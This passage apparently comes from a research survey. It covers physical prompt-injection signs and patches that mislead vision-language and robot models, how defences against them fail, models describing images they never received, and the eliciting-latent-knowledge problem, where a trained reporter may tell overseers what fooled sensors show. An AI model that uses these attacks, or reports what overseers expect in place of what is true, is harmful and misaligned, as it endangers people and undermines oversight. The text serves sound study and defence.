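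The wording mattered more than the colours, but both helped. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3 percent of the time, good words in plain colours 25.5 percent, and good words in optimised colours 72.8 percent. Designing a separate sign for each view raised the rate to 84.4 percent on those views, but those signs worked only 48.4 percent of the time from new views. An attacker who doesn't know exactly where the camera will be therefore does better with a sign designed for many views.

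The physical test used a small robotic car with another robot blocking its way. Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and photographed them with the car's camera from various positions and in different light. GPT-4o gave the command to drive on 4.3 percent of the time without a sign, 87.8 percent with a sign on the other robot and 92.5 percent with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4, 54.3 and 42.1 percent. These are rates of unsafe commands in response to photographs, so they don't measure how often a moving car would crash.

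One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the obstacle and the risk of collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think driving on was safe. A test that checked only whether the model had detected the obstacle would have missed the problem.

### Signs for questions the attacker has not heard

People ask assistants many different things, and an attacker usually can't hear the question. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (January 2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues designed signs that don't depend on what the user asks. The attacker knows only public information, such as the system's name.

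The team tested ten models on answering questions, planning tasks and navigating in two simulators, one of city streets and one of indoor spaces. Most attack success rates were above 70 percent, and the highest was 98. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16 to 35 percent. In physical tests, six of the models navigated for a ground vehicle with a camera, and the signs misled them between 80 and 98 percent of the time.

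That success depended on a clear view. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93 percent at one metre to 36 percent at five, and a viewing angle of 60 degrees reduced it to 12 percent. A larger sign would be readable from farther away, and a sign looks larger as a vehicle drives towards it.

Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the word the sign was meant to elicit. By that measure, a model that mentioned the sign's instruction but refused to follow it would still count as fooled. An ordinary navigation answer could also contain a word such as "stop" by chance. The true success rates may therefore be lower.

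*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), a study of smart glasses, used a stricter measure. For example, an attack that used a sign to reverse the direction of an exit counted only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign. Another model judged the answers. The study covered 12 models and six kinds of harm, including a wrong exit direction, a missed danger on stairs and a biased description of a person.

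On 600 digitally altered images, the attacks succeeded up to 96 percent of the time. The physical test used more than 200 photographs of printed signs, taken indoors with Meta smart glasses. In good light and within two metres, signs meant to make the largest Qwen model refuse to answer, give the wrong exit direction or overlook a danger worked every time. Results for two other models varied by task, which a single overall score would hide. GPT-4o never gave the wrong exit direction but overlooked the danger 61.5 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash gave the wrong direction 53.8 percent of the time but never overlooked the danger.

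Distance mattered here too. When it increased from one metre to 2.5 metres, the large Qwen model's success rate over all the tasks fell from 67 percent to 29 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 26 percent to zero.

Larger models were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because they read better. A low attack rate can mean that a model read the sign and disregarded it, or that it couldn't read the sign at all. Ling and colleagues suspect that poor reading explains Claude 3.5 Haiku's low rate. A model that reads poorly may become easier to attack when its developers improve its ability to read text in images, so testers should also ask each model to transcribe the sign.

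### Patches that imitate a robot's arm

A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into robot movements, so an error may reach the motors without first appearing in a written answer. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that these models have to find the robot's own arm in the image before they can plan a movement. Their patch weakens the model's response to the real arm and causes the model to recognize the patch as an arm. The model then plans from the wrong starting point, so the whole movement is wrong.

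The patch caused an average failure rate of 63.68 percent across 12 models in real-to-simulation transfer tests. The best earlier attacks had failure rates between 42.66 and 45.41 percentage points lower. An ordinary picture of a robot arm also worked better than several of the more elaborate attacks, which supports the explanation. Most robot arms have joint sensors, whose readings a printed patch cannot change, so software could compare the arm's position according to those sensors with where the model seems to locate it.

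### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the search. If D is a filter that cleans the image before the model receives it, the attacker now maximises

average over v of error(m(D(scene with P, seen under v)))

A defence that stops every existing pattern may therefore fail against a new one designed to defeat it. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences did not work against their stripes.

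The obvious defence against misleading words in a scene is for the system to take commands only from its operator and treat any text the camera reads as information about the scene. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication suits a closed group, such as a household, but not a public street, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered.

Separation also doesn't stop false information that contains no command, such as the police department's name on an ordinary car or a hypothetical sign that wrongly declares a roof safe. The system also needs evidence that doesn't come from the text. In the robotic car test, a simple distance sensor could have blocked the command to drive on while something stood in the way.

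Filters that remove text face a similar problem. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text gave the strongest protection, but this removes signs the system needs. Masking only suspicious keywords kept useful signs but let more attacks through, because harmful text may contain none of those words.

Li and colleagues built a more selective filter. One program finds the text, a language model scores how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and the filter blurs any text scoring above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It cut the attack success rate against the large Qwen model on the three worst tasks from 100 percent to between 11.5 and 15.3 percent. A second defence, inside the model, weakens parts of its image data that differ too much from a version cleaned by the filter. Text that the filter misses may therefore get past both defences.

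Li and colleagues call the defences prototypes, and their main results do not include an attacker who knows how the defences work. Such an attacker could run the same public programs and look for wording that scores below 0.7. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful wordings, and the attacker tries 100 of them at home. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

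1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

and the attacker needs to print only that one.

Another defence is to compare several views. Suppose a third lens forms a second stereo pair with a gap of 20 centimetres. For the striped object 7 metres away, the candidates nearest the true distance are 5.25, 7 and 10.5 metres for the first pair, and about 5.8, 7 and 8.75 metres for the second. Only 7 metres appears in both lists. But 3.5 metres also fits both pairs, with the match off by three stripes in the first and five in the second. An attacker who knew the two gaps could try to make both pairs measure that distance.

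More views also help less if a model has learned to expect depth where there is none. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected nearly 3,000 scenes containing flat pictures that look three-dimensional. These illusions fooled leading single-view, two-view and multi-view models.

A certified defence against patches offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. One version cuts the image into strips, classifies each strip separately and takes a vote. A patch can change only the votes of the strips it touches. If it touches k strips, it can take at most k votes from the winner and give them to the runner-up, so the result is safe when

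winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2k

Suppose 70 of 100 strips vote for "stop sign" and 20 for "speed limit". The lead is 50 votes, so a patch touching 24 strips or fewer can't change the result, whatever is printed on it and even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

The attacker can use a bigger patch, though, or wait for the car to come closer. A poster that covers 24 strips at 10 metres covers 48 at 5 metres. The method can also reduce ordinary accuracy, because each strip contains so little of the scene. Burbano and colleagues suggest provable defences against misleading signs as future work, but this is difficult because a distant, genuine stop sign also covers only a few strips, and the car has to let it change the decision.

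## Whether a vision-language model uses the image it is given

The signs in the previous section misled models through words in the picture, but the words of a user's question can also mislead a model, with no attacker involved. A VLM asked "What colour is the banana in this photo?" will usually answer "yellow", and will usually be right whether or not it used the photo.

### How an image reaches the language model

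In a typical VLM, a network called the vision encoder divides the image into small patches, for example 24 rows of 24, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second network, the projector, converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted lists, called image tokens, form one sequence with the words of the question, and the language model predicts the answer piece by piece from that sequence.

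Nothing in this design forces the model to use the image tokens. Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it can predict many answers from the question alone. Further training then rewards it for giving the right answer a high probability. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculated how much a model loses in this training if it ignores every image:

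extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer A when only the question Q is known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the image V is known too. Suppose 90 percent of the bananas in the training photos are yellow and the rest are green. If the question is what color a banana is, the question alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the photo removes all of it. If the question is whether a door is open, and half the doors are, the photo removes a full bit. The more predictable the answers are from the questions alone, the less using the image lowers the training loss.

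Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it behaves as if it had filled in the most likely picture and answered the question about that picture. This is a hypothesis, but it fits what happens when the image is missing.

### Descriptions of images that never arrived

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images and gave them to models without any images. The questions covered 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The models were GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60 percent of the questions without expressing doubt or mentioning that there was no image, a percentage called the mirage rate.

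Some of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

GPT-5 also judged the answers, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. That would include replies that avoided the question for some other reason, so the true mirage rate may be somewhat lower.

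An ordinary instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised mirage rates to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through the API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed that advantage. Software that adds such a line automatically could therefore lead a model to confidently describe an image that failed to upload.

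A model's description of a missing medical image is likely to include a disease. For each of five kinds of medical image, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times without providing the image. The model often answered "normal" or failed to give a diagnosis, but more of its answers named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer. The researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged it to give one.

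Later models have a similar problem. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. A quarter of the questions came with the right image, and the rest came with a black image or an unrelated real one. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered despite a bad image in 57.3 to 75 percent of all cases. Since 75 percent of the cases had a bad image, the best model answered about 76 percent of those questions and the worst models answered all of them. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Asadi and colleagues, who sent no image.

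### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks with and without their images. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmarks were VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions), MMMU-Pro (university subjects), and two video tests, Video-MME and Video-MMMU. They defined

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

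The models' average scores were between 70 and 80 percent. Benchmark averages ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical benchmarks generally at the upper end.

According to the paper, every model's accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy it gained from them, which means a mirage score above 50 percent. The published counts for three of the benchmarks don't entirely support this. They give the following accuracies without and with images, and the resulting mirage scores:

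| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8% / 61.5% = 71% | 44.9% / 63.5% = 71% | 32.1% / 68.8% = 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% / 65.5% = 67% | 49.2% / 65.9% = 75% | 37.9% / 77.8% = 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% / 76.0% = 63% | 49.6% / 68.0% = 73% | 44.6% / 81.0% = 55% |

Gemini 3 Pro fell just below 50 percent on two of them, though the counts may come from a separate run. It was the most accurate of the three with images and the least accurate without them.

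Mirage scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well random guessing would do. The VQA-RAD questions in this study had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 70 percent with the X-rays and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 71 percent, even though its entire advantage over guessing came from the images.

But the models did better than chance on the benchmarks in the table, and a further experiment showed how well a model can answer test questions from their wording alone. The team trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models the team compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

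The text model was trained on 100,000 examples of the wording of this benchmark's questions and its right and wrong answers, while the radiologists presumably relied on their medical training. The result therefore doesn't mean that a text model can read X-rays better than a radiologist. Its training would help much less with a new patient's X-ray, where there are no multiple-choice options to give away the answer.

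Benchmark builders often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which the prompt does not mention that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate in mirage mode in 23 subjects, more accurate in guess mode in five, and equally accurate in two. If the modes were equally good, a split at least this lopsided in favour of mirage mode would happen by chance about one time in 2,200.

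The researchers infer that the model works differently in the two modes, and that mirage mode draws on hidden patterns that guess mode doesn't use. There are simpler explanations. The extra instruction may have made the model more cautious, or being asked for its reasons may have changed its answers. Comparing the two modes can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a benchmark builder who uses only guess mode will miss some guessable questions.

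### What a high score without images shows

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with the images and 60 right without them. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 75 percent. Two very different models could produce these scores, so we can't conclude that the model ignores the image three quarters of the time.

The first model gets 60 questions right from their wording alone, even when it has the images, and uses the images only to get another 20 right. The second uses the image for every question, but can still guess 60 of the answers when the images are missing. A model that can guess an answer without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as a person who knows the usual colour of a fruit may still look at it before naming its colour.

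The totals don't show how many answers the images changed. If the 60 questions the model got right without the images are all among the 80 it got right with them, the images corrected 20 answers and made none wrong. But the two groups might share as few as 40 questions, in which case the images corrected 40 answers and made 20 wrong.

A photo of a green banana would distinguish the two models, because the first would answer "yellow" and the second "green". When the banana is yellow, both answer correctly, but only the second model's report is grounded. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images. Their results are strong evidence that these benchmarks can't measure how much the models use images.

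Other benchmarks give very different results. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses 540 images with their original questions and adds four newly generated questions for each image. Six open models, which anyone can download, answered 40 to 69 percent of the original questions correctly with the images but only 5 to 9 percent without them, so their mirage scores were below 25 percent.

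Part of the difference may come from the form of the questions. Random guessing would score 25 percent on questions with four options and 20 percent on questions with five, so a score of 5 percent suggests that most of these questions had no options or that the models often declined to answer. The study didn't test the companies' larger models without images, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

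With the images present, all 11 models in the study did worst on questions written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal's score, for example, fell from 49.8 percent on the original questions to 10 percent on these. Singla and colleagues treat this drop as a sign that models rely on the wording of familiar questions. But the new questions were also harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8 percent of their supposed answers, so the drop alone doesn't measure that reliance.

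### Changing only the detail in question

A stronger test leaves the image in place and changes only the detail that the question asks about. Suppose 100 photos each show a red mug and a white towel, and the question is what colour the mug is. The tester makes two edited copies of each photo, one with a blue mug and one with a blue towel. If the model answers "blue" for 70 of the blue mugs and 15 of the blue towels, then

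effect of the mug's colour = 70% − 15% = 55 percentage points

The blue towel is the control. Without it, the tester couldn't tell whether the model was responding to the mug or to blue anywhere in the picture. It also shows whether traces of the editing affect the answer.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran part of this test on open models using POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in a photo. They had noticed that deleting 75 percent of the image tokens at random lowered accuracy by only about 3 percent for two of the models. This wasn't decisive, because the vision encoder may already have spread information from each patch to the others, so they then edited the photos themselves.

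The photos all contained the object in question. In one version, the researchers blacked out the exact shape of the object, and in another they blacked out a box around it. In a third, they used an image-editing model to replace it with something else and checked the results by hand, which left 117 usable photos. The table shows how often each model still said that the object was there:

| Model | Original photo | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
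|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The columns for blacked-out objects are hard to interpret because "yes" may be a reasonable inference from the picture. A black patch in the shape of a giraffe still looks like a giraffe, and a black box over a baseball player's hand could well be hiding a glove. The last column is better evidence, because the object is gone and something else is visibly in its place. All six models changed many of their answers, so they do use the image, but they still reported the missing object in 27 to 63 percent of the photos. They were probably relying on the rest of the scene, as a person might expect a glove at a baseball game.

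The study had no control like the blue towel, so some of the fall from 97 to 71 percent might have happened with a black box anywhere in the photo. This matters less for the answers that stayed "yes" after a replacement, because those are wrong whatever else the editing did.

An answer can also stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin:

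Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The average margin was 4.56 for the original photos, or odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes". Blacking out the object's shape reduced the margin to 2.20, or about 9 to 1. Replacing the object reduced it to 1.05, or about 3 to 1. A test that records only the answer would miss most of these changes.

In the "no image" condition of *Seeing without Looking*, the models received a black image, because some of them can't run without an image, according to the paper's supplement. Accuracy on POPE fell to between 50 and 57 percent, about what guessing would produce. When the models could also answer "unknown", five of the seven never said "yes" to a black image, and a sixth did so only once. They usually answered "no", which is correct for a black image. The scoring compared these answers with the original photo and marked about half of them wrong, so the low accuracy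 doesn't show that the models were guessing.

Allowing a model to answer "unknown" does not ensure that it will express uncertainty. When noise made up 75 percent of the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81 percent of the time and Gemma 78 percent, but LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it.

### Mirage Probes

All these tests compare answers. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) instead looks inside the model for signs that it is not using an image it was given. The paper's main results cover two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

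They first needed examples of answers that did and did not use the image. They ran each question with and without its image and labelled the answer given with the image:

- "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words
- "non-mirage-like" if the run without the image expressed uncertainty or said that it needed the image
- "ambiguous" if the run without the image gave a confident but different answer

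They left out the ambiguous cases and rephrased each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes one version produced a mirage-like answer and another a non-mirage-like one. Because these pairs had the same image and almost the same question, the two kinds of answer were harder to tell apart by topic or wording.

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the label from the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The plain probe used activations from the run with the image. The difference probe subtracted the activations without the image from those with it. For comparison, a third classifier used only the words of the answer. The table gives their accuracy after training on the paired questions, where guessing would score about 50 percent:

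| Model and benchmark | Plain probe | Difference probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

The difference probe's high accuracy may partly come from detecting how the label was made, because the label depends on what the model did without the image and the probe uses activations from a run without the image. The plain probe avoids that overlap, but it did only modestly better than predictions from the words. In a variant that used activations from another part of Ovis, predictions from the words did slightly better than the probe on MedXpertQA. That comparison had only 18 paired examples for training, so it is weak evidence either way.

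The labels also have the same weakness as the mirage score. A model that uses a photo of a yellow banana to name its colour will give the same answer without the photo, and may well be labelled mirage-like. The probes might therefore be detecting questions with guessable answers rather than cases where the model ignored the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. One is textual bias, where the model answers from the question's wording alone. The other is a spurious image, where the model forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes usually worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer. Another model classified 98 percent of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58 percent on MMMU-Pro and 50 percent on MedXpertQA.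 Perhaps VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images, while the other two produce a mixture that is harder for one probe to detect.

Other results fit this less well. When the team trained separate probes on questions that did and did not seem to need the image, accuracy didn't improve. They also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the projector, although a spurious image could form later, inside the language model. The benchmarks also differ in subject, question format and many other ways, any of which could affect a probe.

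A causal test would change the activations and see whether the answers change. If w is the direction that the probe uses and h is an activation, a researcher could remove that direction:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) × w

If the model then began to answer "green" for green bananas, the direction would be helping to cause the mirages, but if nothing changed, the direction would be only a by-product. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave such tests to future work and describe their two causes as a hypothesis.

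### Removing guessable questions from a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for comparing models more fairly. The tester first runs every model on the benchmark without images, removes each question that at least one model got right, and then runs the models on the remaining questions with their images.

For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 23 to 26 percent of the questions in the three benchmarks. Accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent for GPT-5.1, from 63.5 to 22.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68.8 to 23.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MMMU-Pro hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The other two models swapped places on two benchmarks, but were only one or two percentage points apart afterwards.

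The method removes many questions by luck. MicroVQA has five options per question, so if three models guessed at random and independently, the chance that at least one of them got a question right would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

B-Clean would then remove about half the questions even if their wording revealed no answers. It removed 77 percent, so the wording probably did reveal some, but the figure overstates how many.

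GPT-5.1's 15.4 percent is below the 20 percent expected from random guessing because the filter removes every question the model guessed correctly without the images. If it gave the same answers with the images, it would score zero on the remaining questions. Any correct answer on the cleaned benchmark therefore differs from the model's earlier guess, although some answers change by chance between runs. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the results only to compare models included in the filtering.

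### Contrastive decoding

B-Clean changes the test and leaves the model as it was. Visual contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses its words. For each word of the answer, the model runs once with the real image v and once with a distorted copy v′. If s(w | v) is the model's raw score for the word w, the new score is

new score = (1 + α) × s(w | v) − α × s(w | v′)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the photo shows a green banana:

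| Word | Score with real image | Score with distorted image | New score when α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Green | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The model would otherwise have answered "yellow". That word scores almost as well without a clear picture, so the subtraction removes most of its advantage, and the model answers "green".

The main drawback is having to run the model twice for every word. The subtraction can also favor an absurd word that scores especially badly with the distorted image, so the method normally keeps only words that were reasonably likely with the original image.

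Contrastive decoding does not help when the image is missing. If v and v′ are both blank, the model produces the same scores for each, and the formula returns the original score. Ahmed and colleagues make the related point that the method addresses invented details in a valid image, which is a different problem from answering about an invalid one.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues addressed that second problem with a training method called TIDE. Each training question appears four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong images might be another patient's X-ray and a scanned invoice. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline in the other three cases.

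They applied this to ten models, some more than once with different random settings, and tested them on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45.0 to 88.2 percent of the bad images before training and 2.9 to 18.1 percent afterwards. Mirages about black images disappeared, and those that remained mostly involved wrong images of the right kind. People find these hard too, since two human judges disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with black images.

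However, the trained models sometimes decline to answer when the image is valid. In four training runs of the same model, they did so for 3.5 to 25 percent of valid images. Suppose a hospital system receives 10,000 questions, 100 of them with a bad image, and training cuts the mirage rate on those 100 from 70 to 10 percent, preventing 60 mirages. At the reported rates, the system would also refuse about 350 to 2,500 valid questions, or roughly 6 to 41 for every mirage prevented. That may be acceptable if someone can quickly check the image and ask again.

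TIDE also has an earlier stage that trains the projector to match questions with the right images. The team proved that a related form of this training would rule out models that ignore images. But when they trained a model that way, its mirage rate stayed close to the original level, so the proof doesn't explain the improvement. Their experiments suggest that the improvement came from the black and wrong images, since training the model to refuse in general did not have the same effect.

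A model could also learn to reject the wrong picture without learning to read details from the right one. For example, it could recognise that a photo shows the kitchen in question and still guess the colour of the mug. Training pairs that differ only in the mug's colour would address that more directly.

Singla and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for correct answers to questions that need the image. They trained it separately on each of their four kinds of generated question, and its accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points. On questions from new sources, it rose from 40.9 percent to between 48.6 and 58.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that some of the first gain may come from learning the required answer format. The gain on new sources is better evidence that the training helped. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used the image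 more, but testing it again on altered images would.

### Checking the image before the model answers

Ordinary software can catch a missing or blank image without using the model. The program that sends the question can check whether a file is attached and whether its pixels vary, then ask the user to try again if either check fails. These checks take almost no computing time, but they don't catch a real picture of the wrong thing.

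Miah and colleagues built a detector for images that are irrelevant to the question. It uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, to compare the question with each patch of the image. When the image is relevant, some patches usually match the question increasingly well in CLIP's later layers. If none do, the detector blocks the question.

The detector alone let through 10 percent of the bad images, which amounted to 7.5 percent of all cases. Adding more signals, including the VLM's own assessment of whether the image was relevant, reduced the share of bad images let through to between 7.9 and 9.6 percent. The full system took 2.85 seconds per question, compared with 2.68 for the VLM alone.

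The detector also blocks some valid images. The version based only on CLIP correctly classified 83.5 percent of cases as relevant, unrelated or blank. It let a bad image through in 7.5 percent and made other errors in the remaining 9 percent. Some of those other errors confused blank images with unrelated ones, which is harmless because the detector blocks both. If all of them had involved valid images, the detector would have blocked 36 percent of the valid images in the test.

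## Models trained on sensor readings: reporting the world or the reading

A model can use every reading it receives and still learn to report the wrong thing if the people who label its training data can see only the readings. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that guards a diamond to explain the problem.

An AI system runs the doors, locks and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. For each plan the system might carry out, a trained predictor forecasts the video that the vault's camera would record, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. The system then looks for plans that would get a good rating. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to rely on the forecast video. If a plan would let a thief put a screen in front of the camera and then take the diamond, the video may still show a diamond.

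The predictor has to take the screen into account to forecast that picture correctly, so Christiano and colleagues say that it "knows" about the tampering. They mean roughly that its internal calculations represent the tampering, which makes its forecasts more accurate. (The indistinguishability argument from the first section doesn't rule this out, because the predictor receives the plan as well as the camera's readings.) They consider adding a reporter, a part of the model that takes in the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

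### Two reporters that fit the same training data

The difficulty is in training the reporter to give the right answers. The argument has five premises:

1. The training answers come from people who see only the video and the plan.
2. Training could produce a reporter that translates the predictor's internal state into an answer. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator.
3. Training could also produce a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. They call this the human simulator.
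4. Whenever the readings are honest and people interpret them correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer.
5. Training scores a reporter only on its answers.

It follows that training data of this kind can't decide between the two. They differ only in cases where the readings would fool a person:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
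|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a badly hung photograph | A diamond, with the photograph's edges visible | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | A diamond | No | Yes |
| A fault replays old video of an empty vault | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

The direct translator's correct "no" behind the perfect screen isn't a grounded report by the first section's definition, because its information comes from the plan rather than through the camera. The plan is more like the crossing guard's radio message, which can make a report dependable even though it doesn't come through the camera.

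Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If a reflection fools the labellers in 10 of 1,000 training examples, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990, so training favours the human simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, but the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the system has information about the jam, an honest answer would rely on the other measurements or on how windy the place usually is. A system that had learned to give the same answers as evaluators who trust the gauge would answer "no wind".

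If the evaluators' mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will provably simulate the evaluators. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates them.

The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training may go wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that favour honest systems for reasons other than their answers. Ordinary training favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, but Christiano and colleagues found it unclear which of the two reporters it would produce.

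### Three proposed solutions

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one possible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would usually fail.

One proposal is to penalise complexity. If both reporters fit the training data perfectly, a penalty on program length would select the shorter one. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the scene, while the direct translator only has to find where the predictor represents the diamond.

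The counterexample is a predictor with a very large and unfamiliar model of the world. Suppose simulating a person takes 1,000 lines of code. If the predictor represents the vault as ordinary objects, translation might take only 50 lines, so the penalty selects the translator. If it represents the vault as individual atoms, defining "diamond" and "vault" might take 5,000 lines, so the penalty selects the simulator.

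One could penalise computing time instead. The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to reason through the scene as a person would each time it answers a question. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was more promising, but it works only if the training examples are hard enough to make simulating a person slow.

Another proposal is to require consistency. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that uses a series of thefts. In the first, the thief takes one second to raise a screen in front of the camera, and each later thief takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two milliseconds, so the whole movement fits between two camera frames.

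The direct translator reports a theft every time. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, although almost nothing about the scene has changed. So a penalty on sudden changes of answer would seem to favour the translator.

To apply the penalty, however, the developers must be able to tell when two scenes are nearly the same. The obvious measure is how close the predictor's internal states are. But a predictor might represent the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. The translator's correct answers would then change sharply between neighbouring states, and the penalty could favour the simulator.

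People could also compare a reporter's answers across many scenes and look for suspicious patterns. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to give whatever answers look most consistent to people, though they say their argument is far from conclusive.

The most practical proposal is to add examples for which the developers install extra cameras, microphones or vibration sensors. The labellers see the extra readings, but the model isn't asked to predict them. The labels are then correct in some cases where the main camera is wrong, and a reporter that simulates a person watching only the main camera gets those cases wrong.

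Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that training might produce a better simulator, which predicts every sensor's readings and works out what a person would conclude from them all. This simulator would still fail whenever a scene fooled every sensor. The developers could ask the model to predict readings from sensors they never installed, but it has learned only from real ones. It might treat the description of a nonexistent sensor as a sign that something odd is going on, which would make its prediction useless.

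These objections are weaker for a car than for the vault. The vault's system searches through plans and may find one that fools every sensor, but a car's perception model doesn't choose the mud or roadside laser that corrupts its readings. On a test track, engineers can measure a pedestrian's position, spoof one sensor and label the recording with the measured position. Training on these recordings should help the model handle the kinds of false reading they include, but there is no guarantee that it will help with other kinds.

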